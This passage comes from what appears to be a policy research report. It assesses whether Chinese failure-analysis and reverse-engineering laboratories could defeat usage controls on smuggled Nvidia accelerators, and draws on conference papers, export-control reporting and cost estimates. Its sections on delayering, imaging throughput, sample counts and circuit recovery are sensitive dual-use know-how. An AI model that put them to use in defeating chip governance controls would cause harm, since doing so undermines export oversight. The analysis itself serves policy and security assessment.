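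SMIC's 14 nm papers are more about manufacturing problems than laboratory methods. IEEE's *2017 China Semiconductor Technology International Conference* (2017), the proceedings of a meeting in Shanghai, lists SMIC papers on why 14 nm fins bend, the layers of metal in the gate, and lithography. SMIC started selling 14 nm chips two years later. Another SMIC paper, whose title doesn't specify a process, describes how changing a cleaning step reduced voids in the metal wiring and improved yield. SMIC very likely cut chips open to see the voids, but the title doesn't mention any instrument.

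### HiSilicon's own analysts

HiSilicon also had failure analysts, although it owned no chip factory. In July 2018, eleven of its employees and one from Huawei presented a paper at a failure-analysis symposium in Singapore, according to the symposium's program (IEEE 2018). The paper analyzed a short circuit in the first metal layer of a 3D chip, which is built from stacked dies. Shorts in such a stack are hard to find because one die can block the view of another. The paper's title also refers to memory as a "known good die," meaning one that passed its tests before assembly.

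TSMC made HiSilicon's best chips in 2018, and a foundry normally investigates its own defects. But a designer with its own laboratory can check independently whether a failure comes from its design, the factory or the packaging. HiSilicon's analysts may also have more relevant experience for studying foreign accelerators than SMIC's, because they work on finished, packaged chips, while a foundry's analysts mostly study wafers from their own production line.

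The program lists only the paper's title and authors, not the instruments, the process generation or the result. This listing is good evidence that HiSilicon had a failure-analysis team of some size before the United States cut off its supply, but weak evidence of the team's skill.

### An error that matters for N+3

By June 2022, SMIC was studying "pitch walking", an error that affects N+3. IEEE's *2022 China Semiconductor Technology International Conference* (2022) lists a paper by eight SMIC engineers on this error in self-aligned quadruple patterning, which SMIC probably uses to make N+3's fins. The technique uses two rounds of coating with film to turn each printed line into four fins.

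Let P be the distance from one printed line to the next, m the width of the printed line, s₁ the thickness of the first film and s₂ that of the second, which sets the width of the fins. The distances between neighboring fins, measured from center to center, then repeat in this order:

s₁ + s₂, m − s₂, s₁ + s₂, P − m − 2s₁ − s₂.

The four distances add up to P. If P is 128 nanometers and everything else is right, each distance is 32 nanometers. If the first film is 1 nanometer too thick, they become 33, 32, 33 and 30. The fins are now unevenly spaced (they "walk"), and a 1-nanometer error has narrowed the smallest gap by 2 nanometers. Etching may then cut deeper in some gaps than in others, and a later mask that removes unwanted fins may cut into a good one.

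SMIC's engineers simulated this error and estimated how much variation the process could tolerate. Simulation isn't failure analysis in the strict sense, since it doesn't require opening a chip, but it is only useful if its film thicknesses and etching behavior match the real ones, which engineers usually check with cross-sections. The paper is the most direct public evidence that SMIC's own staff in Shanghai worked on a problem specific to its densest chips, more than three years before N+3 products went on sale.

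### Why the record stops

No paper here shows SMIC or HiSilicon analysts finding a fault in a 7 nm-class chip. By contrast, TSMC described fault isolation on its A16 process in 2025. The list of papers from IEEE (2023) also includes an analysis of a broken connection on a "single-digit nanometer" process, and one of that paper's authors worked at Samsung in 2018.

SMIC has good reasons to keep quiet. CSIS explains that under the October 2022 U.S. rules, a U.S. company may not supply a factory that it knows makes logic chips at 16 nm or below. If SMIC published a paper showing an American nanoprober at work on an N+2 chip, the instrument's maker would know that SMIC makes such chips, and SMIC could lose the parts and service it still receives. The paper would also help American officials decide which instruments to control next.

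The change in the titles of SMIC's papers fits this explanation. In 2017, three titles named 14 nm. In the device and lithography chapters of the 2022 proceedings, after the United States had blacklisted SMIC, one title names 22 nm, but those on denser processes refer only to "FinFET technology" or "advanced nodes." SMIC evidently still let its engineers publish, but perhaps not name the process they were working on. Sanctions don't explain everything, though, because SMIC also had no paper at the 2018 symposium in Singapore, more than two years before its own blacklisting.

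The lack of published papers is only weak evidence that SMIC has no laboratory able to analyze 7 nm-class chips. Suppose that, before searching, we put the chance that it has one at 80 percent. If a capable company would publish such work 70 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 55 percent. If it would publish only 10 percent of the time, which is much more realistic for a sanctioned company like SMIC, the estimate should fall only to 78 percent.

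Patents wouldn't settle the matter either, because an applicant has to describe a method but doesn't have to show that it has ever used the method to find a fault, and companies patent many methods they never use. A patent on preparing a sample or editing a circuit would show that the company had employed people who understood the problem, which SMIC's older papers already show.

### Laboratories in China that China may not direct

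Foreign companies do some of the failure analysis in China. *Study on different failure mechanisms of MOSFET caused by different oxide defects* (2024) reports two kinds of defect that make transistors leak current in 14 nm FinFET technology. The study probably comes from a laboratory in China owned by NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, rather than from a Chinese chipmaker. IEEE's list of papers (2024) does not give the authors' employers, but one author, Gaojie Wen, worked for NXP's Chinese branch in 2018. Another, Shijun Zheng, wrote a second paper in 2024 with two other people who were at that branch in 2018.

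NXP's staff in China contributed to six papers at the 2018 symposium, and HiSilicon's contributed to one. NXP's staff isolated faults in the connection between two dies, probed circuits with lasers, and located shorts by detecting the small voltages that heating produces. So China has more trained failure analysts than its own companies employ, and counting papers from Chinese addresses overstates what Chinese companies have achieved. Beijing can't count on NXP to examine another company's chip, but a Chinese employer could hire NXP's analysts.

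Other papers can't be linked to a company. For example, IEEE (2021) lists a study of how layout affects the breakdown of the insulation under the gate in "sub-16nm" FinFETs, but doesn't give the authors' employers. Even if they worked for a Chinese chip designer, the study would probably be weak evidence that the company could find an unknown fault in a processor, because such studies usually involve stressing test structures until they fail, which takes less skill.

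### Copying TSMC

Heise repeats earlier reports that SMIC copied its 7 nm technology from N7, TSMC's first 7 nm process. The speed of SMIC's progress makes this plausible, because a company that knows which materials, layers and sequence of steps worked for a competitor can skip many failed experiments. When TechInsights found 7 nm features in SMIC's mining chip in 2022, the last SMIC process it had seen was 14 nm. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* calls the change "a big jump in technology."

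However, SMIC did not copy every dimension. N+2's gates are farther apart than those of N6, TSMC's refinement of N7, while the wires in its second-lowest layer are much closer together. SMIC's engineers therefore had to make some of these layers work at spacings where TSMC's settings would have been wrong. N+3 differs even more because its lowest wires are finer. If SMIC did copy N7, that explains much less about N+3 than about the mining chips.

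Even an exact copy of a recipe can fail on different machines, a risk that Huali faces too. A recipe for plasma etching, for example, specifies gases, pressure, power and time, but the shape of the resulting trench also depends on the design of the chamber and the wear on its parts. In 2017 SMIC's engineers published two papers on this problem, one comparing how different etching machines performed in double patterning and the other on tuning an etching step for a different type of machine. When a copied step leaves a void or a short, engineers can't locate the fault from the original recipe alone. The stolen document helps mainly by showing what the structure should have looked like.

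SMIC's legal history supports this. TSMC sued SMIC in 2003, alleging that it had obtained trade secrets by hiring away TSMC employees, and SMIC settled for $175 million in 2005. TSMC sued again in 2006. In November 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC shares. Su and colleagues presented their analysis of the 65 nm failure that same month. So while SMIC was, according to the jury, misusing TSMC's secrets, it was also running a laboratory that could find a missing implant in a single transistor.

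### Hired engineers and foreign advisers

Experienced engineers bring knowledge that isn't written down, such as which machine to suspect when a familiar failure appears. SMIC's best-known recruit is Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who later worked for Samsung. He became SMIC's co-chief executive in 2017, and SMIC was producing 14 nm chips two years later.

Hiring affects step 3 differently from copying. A recruit reduces how many chips the laboratory has to open, so SMIC's products become weaker evidence of how much analysis the laboratory did. But the recruit works for a Chinese company in China and teaches Chinese colleagues. Where the skill came from matters little for judging what China can do now, as long as the people who have it stay or have trained others.

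Foreign advisers are easier to lose. After the American rules of October 2022, the foreign advice CSIS's sources described came only from people who were not "U.S. persons," a category that includes American citizens and permanent residents. But N+2 had been in development since at least early 2020. About three quarters of the time from then to the Mate60 Pro's launch had passed before the rules took effect, so Americans could have helped with most of the work.

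N+3 is therefore better evidence of what SMIC can do without American advisers, because its first known product appeared three years after the rule and the process needed finer patterning than N+2. But SMIC may have begun developing N+3 before the rule, and advisers from other countries could still help. Multiple sources told CSIS that South Korean companies were replacing American suppliers and training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories. Once trained, the staff can work without the Koreans, at least until they meet a problem the training didn't cover.

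### Help from equipment makers

Equipment makers also know a lot about faults because they see the same problems at many customers. In 2022 the Shanghai branch of Lam Research, an American maker of etching machines, published simulations of how fins bow during etching and of different ways to cut the long lines that double patterning produces. SMIC faced both problems. That year an SMIC engineer also co-wrote a lithography paper with someone in Oregon at Mentor Graphics, whose software helps chipmakers design masks.

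Knowledge may also have flowed the other way, from SMIC to an American supplier. Qingpeng Wang, the first author of a 2017 SMIC paper on controlling fin width, has the same name and specialty as the first author of a 2022 paper from a Lam Research company in Shanghai. If they are the same person, Lam was relying partly on expertise developed at SMIC.

Of all the foreign sources of help, an equipment maker comes closest to replacing a local laboratory. SMIC could send it a failed wafer, and the equipment maker's engineers could cut the cross-section, identify the cause and return a corrected recipe. This would work best for faults linked to one machine, and badly for faults caused by interactions between different suppliers' machines, because each supplier knows only its own step. A chipmaker with thousands of failures a year could also hardly send them all abroad, and SMIC would have to show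 its most sensitive process to a company that serves its competitors.

Copied recipes, recruits, advisers and suppliers probably saved SMIC a lot of time, but even with this help, it is implausible that SMIC reached N+3 without a substantial laboratory in China. Its staff had the necessary skills at 65 nm, bought instruments for 28 nm, and were working on quadruple patterning by 2022. SMIC's own employees therefore very likely localized and cross-sectioned most of the faults in its 7 nm-class chips, but it is much less certain that they solved the hardest ones without foreign help.

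### What would survive a cutoff

A Chinese laboratory with Chinese staff can still depend on imported equipment. In 2023, industry experts told CSIS that all Chinese equipment makers together could produce less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment that a 7 nm factory needs. Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic equipment market reportedly rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, but mostly for older processes. These figures are old and cover production equipment rather than laboratory instruments, but SMIC also used an imported laboratory instrument, an American nanoprober.

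That instrument is also probably too old for the newest chips. DCG Systems had already launched its replacement when it announced the sale in 2014. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which now owns the product line, uses the nProber IV to demonstrate measurements on a 7 nm chip. SMIC has probably bought newer nanoprobers since 2014, from DCG's successors or another supplier.

SMIC could have bought nanoprobers from companies outside the United States, so an American ban would not have cut it off unless Germany, Japan and the Czech Republic had joined. At the 2018 symposium, the Czech company Tescan and the German company Kleindiek presented nanoprobing on a 10 nm chip, and Hitachi of Japan located a short circuit with needles and an electron beam. In 2024, a group including two people from Kleindiek who had worked on the 2018 paper described finding gate leakage on a 3 nm device. Another Japanese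 company, Hamamatsu, makes instruments for laser probing and contributed to several papers.

American rules already cover spare parts, software updates and maintenance, as well as new machines, for factories that make advanced chips. In practice, they prohibit all American shipments to the two SMIC factories in Shanghai that make its FinFET chips. SMIC had prepared by stockpiling machines and possibly parts, and some of CSIS's sources said it obtained more through shell companies. One source called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant." Others said third parties diverted parts, but that rumors of diverted complete machines were false.

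Failure analysis should be easier to protect from such rules than manufacturing. A lithography machine is useful only in the factory, but an analyst can examine a failed die in another building or city. SMIC could send samples to a commercial or university laboratory, and an instrument maker may have no reason to connect that laboratory with 7 nm production. A chipmaker also needs far fewer laboratory instruments than production machines, so it can more easily stockpile spare parts or strip one instrument to repair another.

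Suppose a laboratory with five nanoprobers loses all outside service, and each instrument then has a 30 percent chance per year of breaking down permanently. After three years, an average of 1.7 would still work, so the laboratory could do only about a third of its former work. But there is an 88 percent chance that at least one would still work. A cutoff like this would badly slow SMIC's yield learning, which requires thousands of analyses a year. It would do much less to stop a small team from studying one model of chip, because that team needs only one good instrument for some months.

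Software is in principle a weaker point, because diagnosis programs need updates to handle new processes. CSIS notes that American suppliers have been barred from renewing Huawei's design-software licenses since 2020. Industry officials told CSIS that Huawei most likely designed the Mate60 Pro's processor with pirated American tools. If so, it could presumably pirate diagnosis software too, though it wouldn't have the supplier's help when something goes wrong.

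A sudden cutoff would probably delay SMIC's laboratories more than disable them. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese memory-chip maker, faced one in December 2022, when the United States banned almost all exports to it, a much stricter measure than any applied to SMIC. YMTC dropped its plans for a 232-layer memory chip, at least for a time. By late 2023, according to press reports cited by CSIS, it was confident enough to restart advanced production because of subsidies, machines from the Netherlands and Japan, equipment it already owned and better Chinese tools. It had also been preparing since 2019, with more than 800 people working full time on replacing American suppliers. SMIC has had even longer to prepare.

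### What the state could ask for

The last part of step 3 is that China can direct these people. Company laboratories exist to improve their own chips, and neither SMIC nor HiSilicon has an obvious commercial reason to break the controls on an Nvidia accelerator. Huawei competes with Nvidia and might want to study its designs, but unlocking smuggled chips would help Nvidia's customers. A state agency would therefore have to ask for the unlocking work.

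The Chinese government would have ways to get SMIC and Huawei to lend it analysts. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The government reportedly told SMIC to license its 7 nm-class processes to Hua Hong, which would have been a much bigger concession than lending out a few analysts. In March 2023 it reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two equipment makers at the center of a new program for self-reliance in chips. CSIS describes Huawei as the effective leader of this group, with privileged influence over policy. That position makes Huawei likely to cooperate, but it could also let the company object if a request took its best analysts away from its own processors.

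The Chinese state can direct only part of the system that produced SMIC's chips. It can assign SMIC's employees, instruments and records to a new task, but it can't order a South Korean trainer, a Japanese instrument maker or the Chinese branch of a Dutch company to help attack a foreign accelerator, at least not without risking the relationship. If foreigners solved SMIC's hardest problems, the team a state agency could assemble would be weaker than SMIC's products suggest.

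State institutes have analysts, but those who publish mostly work on coarser problems. In 2018, CEPREI, a state electronics-testing laboratory, presented papers on voids under power chips and on corroded gold wires, and the National University of Defense Technology presented one on solder joints. A paper from the China Academy of Space Technology is more relevant. Engineers there used a focused ion beam to analyze and improve a start-up circuit, though the title doesn't specify how dense the chip was. These institutes may do more advanced work in secret. If they don't, they would have to borrow or recruit people from industry to analyze foreign AI chips.

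Some of that movement may already be happening without any order. Qiang Wu and Shaofeng Yu worked on SMIC's FinFET processes in 2017. By 2022, researchers with the same names and specialties were at Fudan University in Shanghai, and one of their papers, on memory cells at 3 nm dimensions, also listed the National Integrated Circuit Innovation Center as an affiliation. They specialize in lithography and transistors rather than failure analysis, but failure analysts could make the same move. A state agency could then use their skills without taking anyone away from SMIC.

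## What changes when the chip is someone else's

Step 4 of the inference is that China's ability to analyze Huawei's chips carries over to foreign ones. The instruments work regardless of who made the chip, since an ion beam cuts TSMC's wiring as well as SMIC's. However, a laboratory that buys an Nvidia accelerator doesn't get the kind of design files and tests that HiSilicon has for a Kirin.

### Finding a fault and recovering a design

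Engineers debugging a chip failure have the design, so they know what the chip should do at each point and look for where it does something else. To understand the circuit around a suspected fault, they normally need to trace the wires only one or two gates in each direction.

In reverse engineering, the analyst has to recover the chip's design. The analyst removes the layers one at a time, photographs each one, joins the photographs into a map and traces which wires connect which transistors. The analyst then groups transistors into gates and gates into larger blocks, and tries to work out what each block does. Even a complete circuit diagram leaves out any firmware the chip loads from elsewhere, and that firmware can determine much of what a security block does.

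Failure analysis and reverse engineering both involve removing a chip's layers. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* (Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues, 2017) describes this as often the last step in confirming a defect, and as essential to reverse engineering. A failure-analysis laboratory has therefore practiced the physical part of reverse engineering, but it may have little practice in reconstructing a circuit from images.

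Many fault localization methods work by detecting something abnormal. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis* (2025) compares two packaged iPhone chips, one of them faulty. In the faulty chip, current rose in proportion to voltage, which pointed to a short circuit. A thermal camera that could detect differences of 10 millionths of a degree then showed a hot spot on the faulty chip and nothing on the good one. The researchers used the hot spot to decide where to apply magnetic imaging, then X-rayed the package in three dimensions.

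None of those steps requires a circuit diagram, so an outsider could find a similar short in a foreign chip. But a working usage control isn't a fault, and it gives off about as much heat as any other busy circuit of its size, so comparing a good chip with a bad one doesn't reveal it. The analyst has to know what the control looks like or work it out from the design.

### The two laboratories compared

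The table compares analysts at SMIC and HiSilicon, who study a Huawei chip, with a laboratory that studies an Nvidia accelerator. The example is the H100, from 2022, because it belongs to the generation that China can most easily get.

| | Huawei chip, own analysts | Foreign accelerator, outside laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Design files | Available | None, unless someone steals or hands them over |
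| Test patterns and access | Available, with test circuits open | Ordinary software; test circuits often locked |
| Knowledge of the process | SMIC's own records | Teardowns and past work with TSMC |
| Samples | Many failed dies and part-finished wafers | Packaged chips at about $60,000 each |
| Million transistors per mm² | About 93 (N+2) or 113 (N+3) | About 138 (TSMC N5); more on newer chips |
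| Die size | 107 to about 400 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Packaging | Several dies and stacked memory in the Ascend line | Much the same |
| Countermeasures | Huawei can switch off its own | The designer wants them to stop the analyst |

The biggest difference is that the laboratory doesn't have the design files. Nanoprobing and circuit edit both depend on the layout, so the laboratory has to reconstruct at least part of it before it can use either technique on a chosen circuit. Stolen files would close most of the gap between the laboratory's position and HiSilicon's.

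Test access is nearly as important. *ISTFA 2025 Optical Fault Isolation, Test, and Diagnostics User Group* (2026) reports that Nvidia's William Lo urged designers to build in test features and easy-to-probe layouts earlier in the design cycle. Nvidia can thus prepare a chip for its own analysts while designing it. An outside laboratory can use those features only if Nvidia leaves them accessible on the chips it sells.

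*Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes how engineers located a functional failure on a very advanced chip. They connected the chip directly to a tester, repeated a custom test pattern, and used a camera to detect the heat that spread from the transistors involved. A laboratory in China could buy a comparable camera, but it would not have the test pattern and would have to invent one. It could run ordinary AI software on the chip, but that exercises only the functions that Nvidia chose to expose.

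Unfamiliarity with the process is a smaller obstacle. SMIC's analysts know from company records which materials and layers to expect in SMIC's own chips, while an outsider has to cut up samples to learn this about TSMC's process. But TSMC made the Kirin 9000 for Huawei in 2020 on its 5 nm process, so HiSilicon has already laid out a chip for the same process generation as the H100 and has had finished chips to examine.

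The difference in density is also modest. The length of a typical feature shrinks roughly with the square root of the area per transistor, so by SemiAnalysis's density figures, features on TSMC's N5 are about 18 percent smaller than on N+2 and 9 percent smaller than on N+3. Analysts who can work on N+3 should find the H100's generation a somewhat harder version of the same problem. TSMC's use of EUV to print some layers doesn't affect their work, because they study the finished wires. The gap is wider for Nvidia's latest chips, whose process is about twice as dense as N+3, with features nearly 30 percent smaller.

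Die size matters a great deal for mapping a whole chip, but it hardly affects debugging, where the analyst is usually interested in a few square micrometers. The H100's die is nearly eight times the size of the Kirin 9000S's and contains 80 billion transistors.

Huawei's experience is most relevant in advanced packaging. The H100 has stacks of memory beside its processor, on a shared base of silicon, and the Ascend chips also combine computing dies with stacked memory. HiSilicon's analysts were already tracing shorts in stacked dies in 2018. Keeping a foreign chip running after opening its package would still be difficult. The H100 can draw up to 700 watts, and an analyst who has removed its cooler and thinned its silicon has to remove that heat another way or run only a small part of the chip.

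### Getting samples

Destructive analysis uses up chips. Suppose a laboratory has to expose 15 layers in turn and has a 95 percent chance of exposing each one cleanly. It would get all 15 from a single chip only 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵), but with ten chips, the chance of at least one complete set rises to 99.8 percent. The laboratory could probably manage with fewer chips, because it can fill a gap in one set of images with the same layer from another chip.

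A Chinese state laboratory could afford ten H100-class chips. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on the U.S. Entity List since 2001, bought two Nvidia H200s from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan in October 2026, according to Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. The H200 is closely related to the H100, and ten at that price would cost a little over $600,000.

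The newest chips are harder to get but still obtainable. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that an Israeli security firm detected 32 of these banned chips, though the firm couldn't establish where they were. A related investigation found traces of Blackwell hardware in Chinese AI models, but Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* notes that the developers may have used chips in another country. Renting a chip abroad, in Malaysia for example, doesn't let a laboratory cut it open for analysis.

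Chips known to have entered China would be more useful. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. If that is roughly right, a hundred chips for a laboratory would be about 0.005 percent of that supply.

SMIC's analysts still have advantages that an outside laboratory can't buy. They see many failures, so they can set aside a difficult one and learn from the next. They can also stop a wafer partway through production to examine a layer before others cover it. An outside laboratory studying one particular circuit can't switch to an easier one, and it receives only finished, packaged chips. The high success rates of commercial failure analysis are therefore not a reliable guide to its chances.

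### How much a laboratory can image

The best public experiment on dense chips comes from American engineers. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) set out to remove the layers of a 10 nm chip evenly across its whole area. By TSMC's naming, 10 nm is two generations before 5 nm. Four of the five engineers work for Varioscale, a company that specializes in preparing chips for analysis, and the fifth works for L3Harris, a defense contractor. They say the uses of delayering include security investigations and checking that a chip matches its intended design.

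The engineers started from the back of the chip, which exposed the area around the transistors early. They thinned the silicon to less than 5 micrometers, removed the rest and then took off the wiring layer by layer with a broad beam of argon ions. Water vapor made different materials wear away at similar rates, and the engineers used ultraviolet light from the surface to tell when one layer ended and the next began. After each stage, they photographed the chip with a microscope that scans many electron beams at once. The process destroyed the transistors, so the chip could not run again.

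The images were sharp enough to distinguish individual contacts in memory cells, the contacts and wires just beyond them, and the second metal layer. Some areas wore away more slowly than their surroundings and kept remnants of the previous layer. Contrast also varied along the wires, and the engineers thought this would make it difficult, if not impossible, for conventional rule-based software to extract the structure. In RAVEN, a U.S. intelligence research program on analyzing chips, early attempts with AI had shown more promise.

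The experiment shows that full-chip delayering works at 10 nm, but it did not recover a design. One published image covers about 64 by 50 micrometers, and an H100 would need about 254,000 images of that size for every layer. Taking them would be manageable compared with the rest of the work. At 5 nanometers per pixel, a full image of one H100 layer would have about 33 trillion pixels. A microscope that captured a billion pixels a second would take nine hours to image one layer and less than six days to image 15, plus time to move and refocus the sample.

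Errors in reading the images are a bigger problem. If software misread one transistor in a million, a diagram of the whole H100 would contain 80,000 mistakes. Much of the chip consists of repeated circuits, including 144 copies of its basic computing block, so an analyst could catch many mistakes by comparing the copies. A security block probably appears only once, which rules out that check, but it is also much smaller. At the same error rate, a block of 10 million transistors would contain about ten mistakes, which a patient team might find by hand. The team doesn't need the other 99.99 percent of the chip, so the main uncertainty is whether it can recognize the right block and understand it.

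Measuring a foreign chip is much easier than explaining it, as Western work on Huawei's chips has shown. TechInsights and SemiAnalysis identified and measured SMIC's processes without Huawei's help. TechInsights' *Industry-Leading Reverse Engineering* offers customers this kind of information and evidence that particular circuits infringe a patent. But SemiAnalysis at first mistook part of a memory for an unfamiliar kind of logic. A good Chinese laboratory would probably make the same sort of mistake with an Nvidia chip, but there is no reason to think it would do worse than these laboratories did on a Kirin.

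### Watching a chip run

Images of a chip that isn't running show its structure, but an analyst has to observe a running chip to see which circuit is active during a particular operation. Even Nvidia needs new tools for this. Semiconductor Engineering's *X-Ray Device Alteration (XDA) Of Flip-Chip Packaged FinFET Devices* presents an X-ray method from Nvidia and Sigray, a maker of X-ray instruments. The paper describes infrared methods as indispensable for isolating faults in silicon chips, but X-rays penetrate metal and packaging that stop infrared light. A narrow X-ray beam slightly changes how the transistors under it behave. If a failing test begins to pass when the beam reaches a certain spot, that spot is probably involved in the failure.

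Such a beam can be about 1.6 micrometers wide, enough to cover roughly 200 transistors at the H100's average density. Nvidia's engineers can look up those transistors in the layout and check them against the failing test. An outsider would learn only that one or more of 200 unidentified transistors affected the result. That would narrow a search through 80 billion transistors, but only if the outsider had a test whose result depended on the circuit of interest.

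Backside power delivery will soon make live observation harder for everyone. Electronics360 says failure analysis relies heavily on access through the back of the chip, which is bare silicon in most chips today. Backside power delivery moves the power wiring there, which reduces the voltage lost on the way to the transistors but puts metal in the laser's path. Thermo Fisher Scientific says the transistors then become effectively impossible to reach from the back without first opening a path with an ion beam.

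The H100 and its Blackwell successors don't have backside power, so it would protect only later chips, and even then it wouldn't stop a determined owner. Electron beams can partly replace lasers, as Ke and colleagues explored for TSMC's A16 process, but the analyst needs small openings that don't disturb the circuit, a chip that keeps running in a vacuum, and a way to cool it there. A company debugging its own design can lay out the chip so that important signals surface in convenient places. A designer who fears tampering would prefer to hide the security block's signals from everyone, even though this makes the block harder to debug.

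Backside power is much less of an obstacle to delayering. The extra metal adds more layers to remove, and the Dynamic ELITE work describes a method for getting through it to examine a failure. Backside power will therefore probably widen the gap between what outsiders can photograph and what they can watch in operation.

### Chips built to resist analysis

SMIC's analysts don't face a designer who is trying to stop them, except where Huawei's own security features get in the way. A governed accelerator could contain sensors that detect interference, test circuits that are locked before sale, and keys that the chip erases or never stores in readable form.

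The quality of protection in commercial security hardware varies greatly. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter in a security engineering textbook, reports that its author and his students worked on IBM's 4758, a security processor for banks, from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way to attack its hardware. In 2018 the researcher Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a powered chip inside the Vasco Digipass 270, a small banking device, despite protection techniques once thought adequate. The 4758 held the highest of four grades under the U.S. certification scheme, while experts could often easily attack devices with the second-highest.

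These results are difficult to apply to accelerators. The 4758 dates from the early 2000s, so its chips were far coarser than today's, and it protected them with a sealed enclosure that would be awkward around a 700-watt processor. A dense modern chip is harder to probe than the parts inside the 4758, but it lacks that enclosure. According to the textbook, the attacks seen on high-end modules also exploited flaws in their logic rather than their physical protection. Programmers might therefore be more useful than SMIC's failure analysts to a state that wanted to defeat a usage control.

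### Public evidence from China

No Chinese laboratory appears to have published a physical analysis of a foreign AI chip. The closest thing to an official claim about one concerned Nvidia's H20, which heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* describes as a slimmed-down H100. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so Chinese laboratories could buy samples legally.

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that tracking and remote shutdown were mature technologies in Nvidia's chips. It ordered Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, but didn't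 mention any test, measurement or image of an H20.

Nvidia denied the charge the same day, according to Fortune (2025). Its security chief, David Reber, later wrote that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Thubron's *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*. On August 10 a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster again called the chip unsafe. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) quotes the account's complaint that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, but it does not quote any laboratory finding.

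An image of a tracking circuit in the H20 would have been much more persuasive than statements by American politicians, so the regulator probably had none to publish. This is weak evidence about the skill of Chinese laboratories. If Nvidia told the truth, there was no circuit to find, and a laboratory that examined the chip for an intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its work secret.

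The regulator's request matters more, because it sought documents from the manufacturer, which an outside analyst lacks. The summons wasn't a formal security review, and "supporting materials" need not include a circuit layout, which Nvidia would be unlikely to hand over. But a government that controls access to a large market can bargain for technical information, and even a general description of where a security block sits would spare its analysts some of the hardest work. Nvidia now has less to lose by refusing. By late 2026 it was selling only small numbers of H200s in China, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

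Chinese military procurement records don't show any physical analysis either. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes about 500 cases from 2019 to 2025 in which military units sought Nvidia hardware. One cybersecurity unit wanted servers for cracking passwords, so it meant to use the chips rather than take them apart. The two H200s at Northwestern Polytechnical University went to its management school. The cybersecurity schools at Northwestern Polytechnical and Beihang University wanted to rent access to H200s, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, but the intended use is unclear.

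The best evidence that China can recover circuits from unfamiliar chips comes from Cellixsoft, a Beijing company with no evident role in SMIC's production. Its draft prospectus for a stock market listing, *首次公开发行股票招股说明书*, describes its business of analyzing chips for paying customers with its own software. According to Finet, a Hong Kong financial news site, Cellixsoft takes chips apart and images them. Its software then recognizes the wires and standard cells, produces a circuit list and helps engineers turn it into a readable diagram. The company also helps customers find weaknesses in chips and improve their security. When Finet wrote, the most advanced chip Cellixsoft had analyzed was made at 7 nm.

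Finet's article is undated but uses market figures for 2018, so Cellixsoft's abilities may have improved since. It doesn't say whether the 7 nm work recovered a circuit or only measured the process. It says software can automate most of the analysis for digital chips on the scale of a million, presumably meaning gates. At four transistors per gate, the H100 would have 20 billion gates, 20,000 times as many. Still, Cellixsoft sells chip analysis, a skill that chip production doesn't require, and a state agency could probably hire the company or copy its methods.

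### What carries over well, partly and poorly

Skills in delayering, cross-sectioning and imaging transfer best to foreign chips. The work depends on instruments and experienced staff, samples are affordable, and the H100's features are only slightly finer than those of SMIC's N+3 process. Opening a package with stacked memory also transfers well, because Huawei's own accelerators require it. SMIC's production is reasonably good evidence that China has people who can do this work on foreign chips up to the H100's generation, but weaker evidence that they can do it on the newest chips.

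Nanoprobing and circuit edit skills carry over partly. An analyst who can place a needle on a transistor in a Kirin can probably do it in an H100, but somebody must first map the relevant block so the analyst knows which transistor to choose. Circuit edit also requires that map. It ranks below nanoprobing because the public record doesn't establish that Chinese engineers can do it at this density even with the design files, and because it has less room for error when the operator works from a reconstructed map that may contain mistakes.

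Fault localization carries over poorly to a foreign chip, except for simple shorts and other faults that show up as heat. Yield learning mostly teaches engineers skills they can use only with the design files and many failed dies, such as reading scan diagnosis reports and spotting patterns across failures. Working out what an undocumented circuit does is a different skill, and SMIC's engineers could make good chips without learning it. To study a foreign accelerator, a state agency would need to add reverse engineers like those at Cellixsoft to a team of failure analysts, and stolen design files would help that team more than another ion beam would.

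## What threat assessments say about state laboratories

Step 5 of the inference is that China's laboratories are good enough to threaten the controls on governed accelerators. Hardly any such chips exist yet, so the evidence is mostly expert judgment, much of it from people who design controls and must decide which kind of attacker to defend against.

### How capable an attacker the experts assume

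In January 2024, CNAS distinguished three settings by how much attackers would spend and how much they feared discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and don't care about being discovered. CNAS cited exports of controlled chips to China as an example of a more adversarial setting, where controls would need substantial testing before anyone relied on them.

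These settings describe motives, so the same Chinese laboratory could fit more than one. It would want to avoid detection if China had agreed to inspections, but would have much less reason to if it were working on smuggled chips that no inspector could reach.

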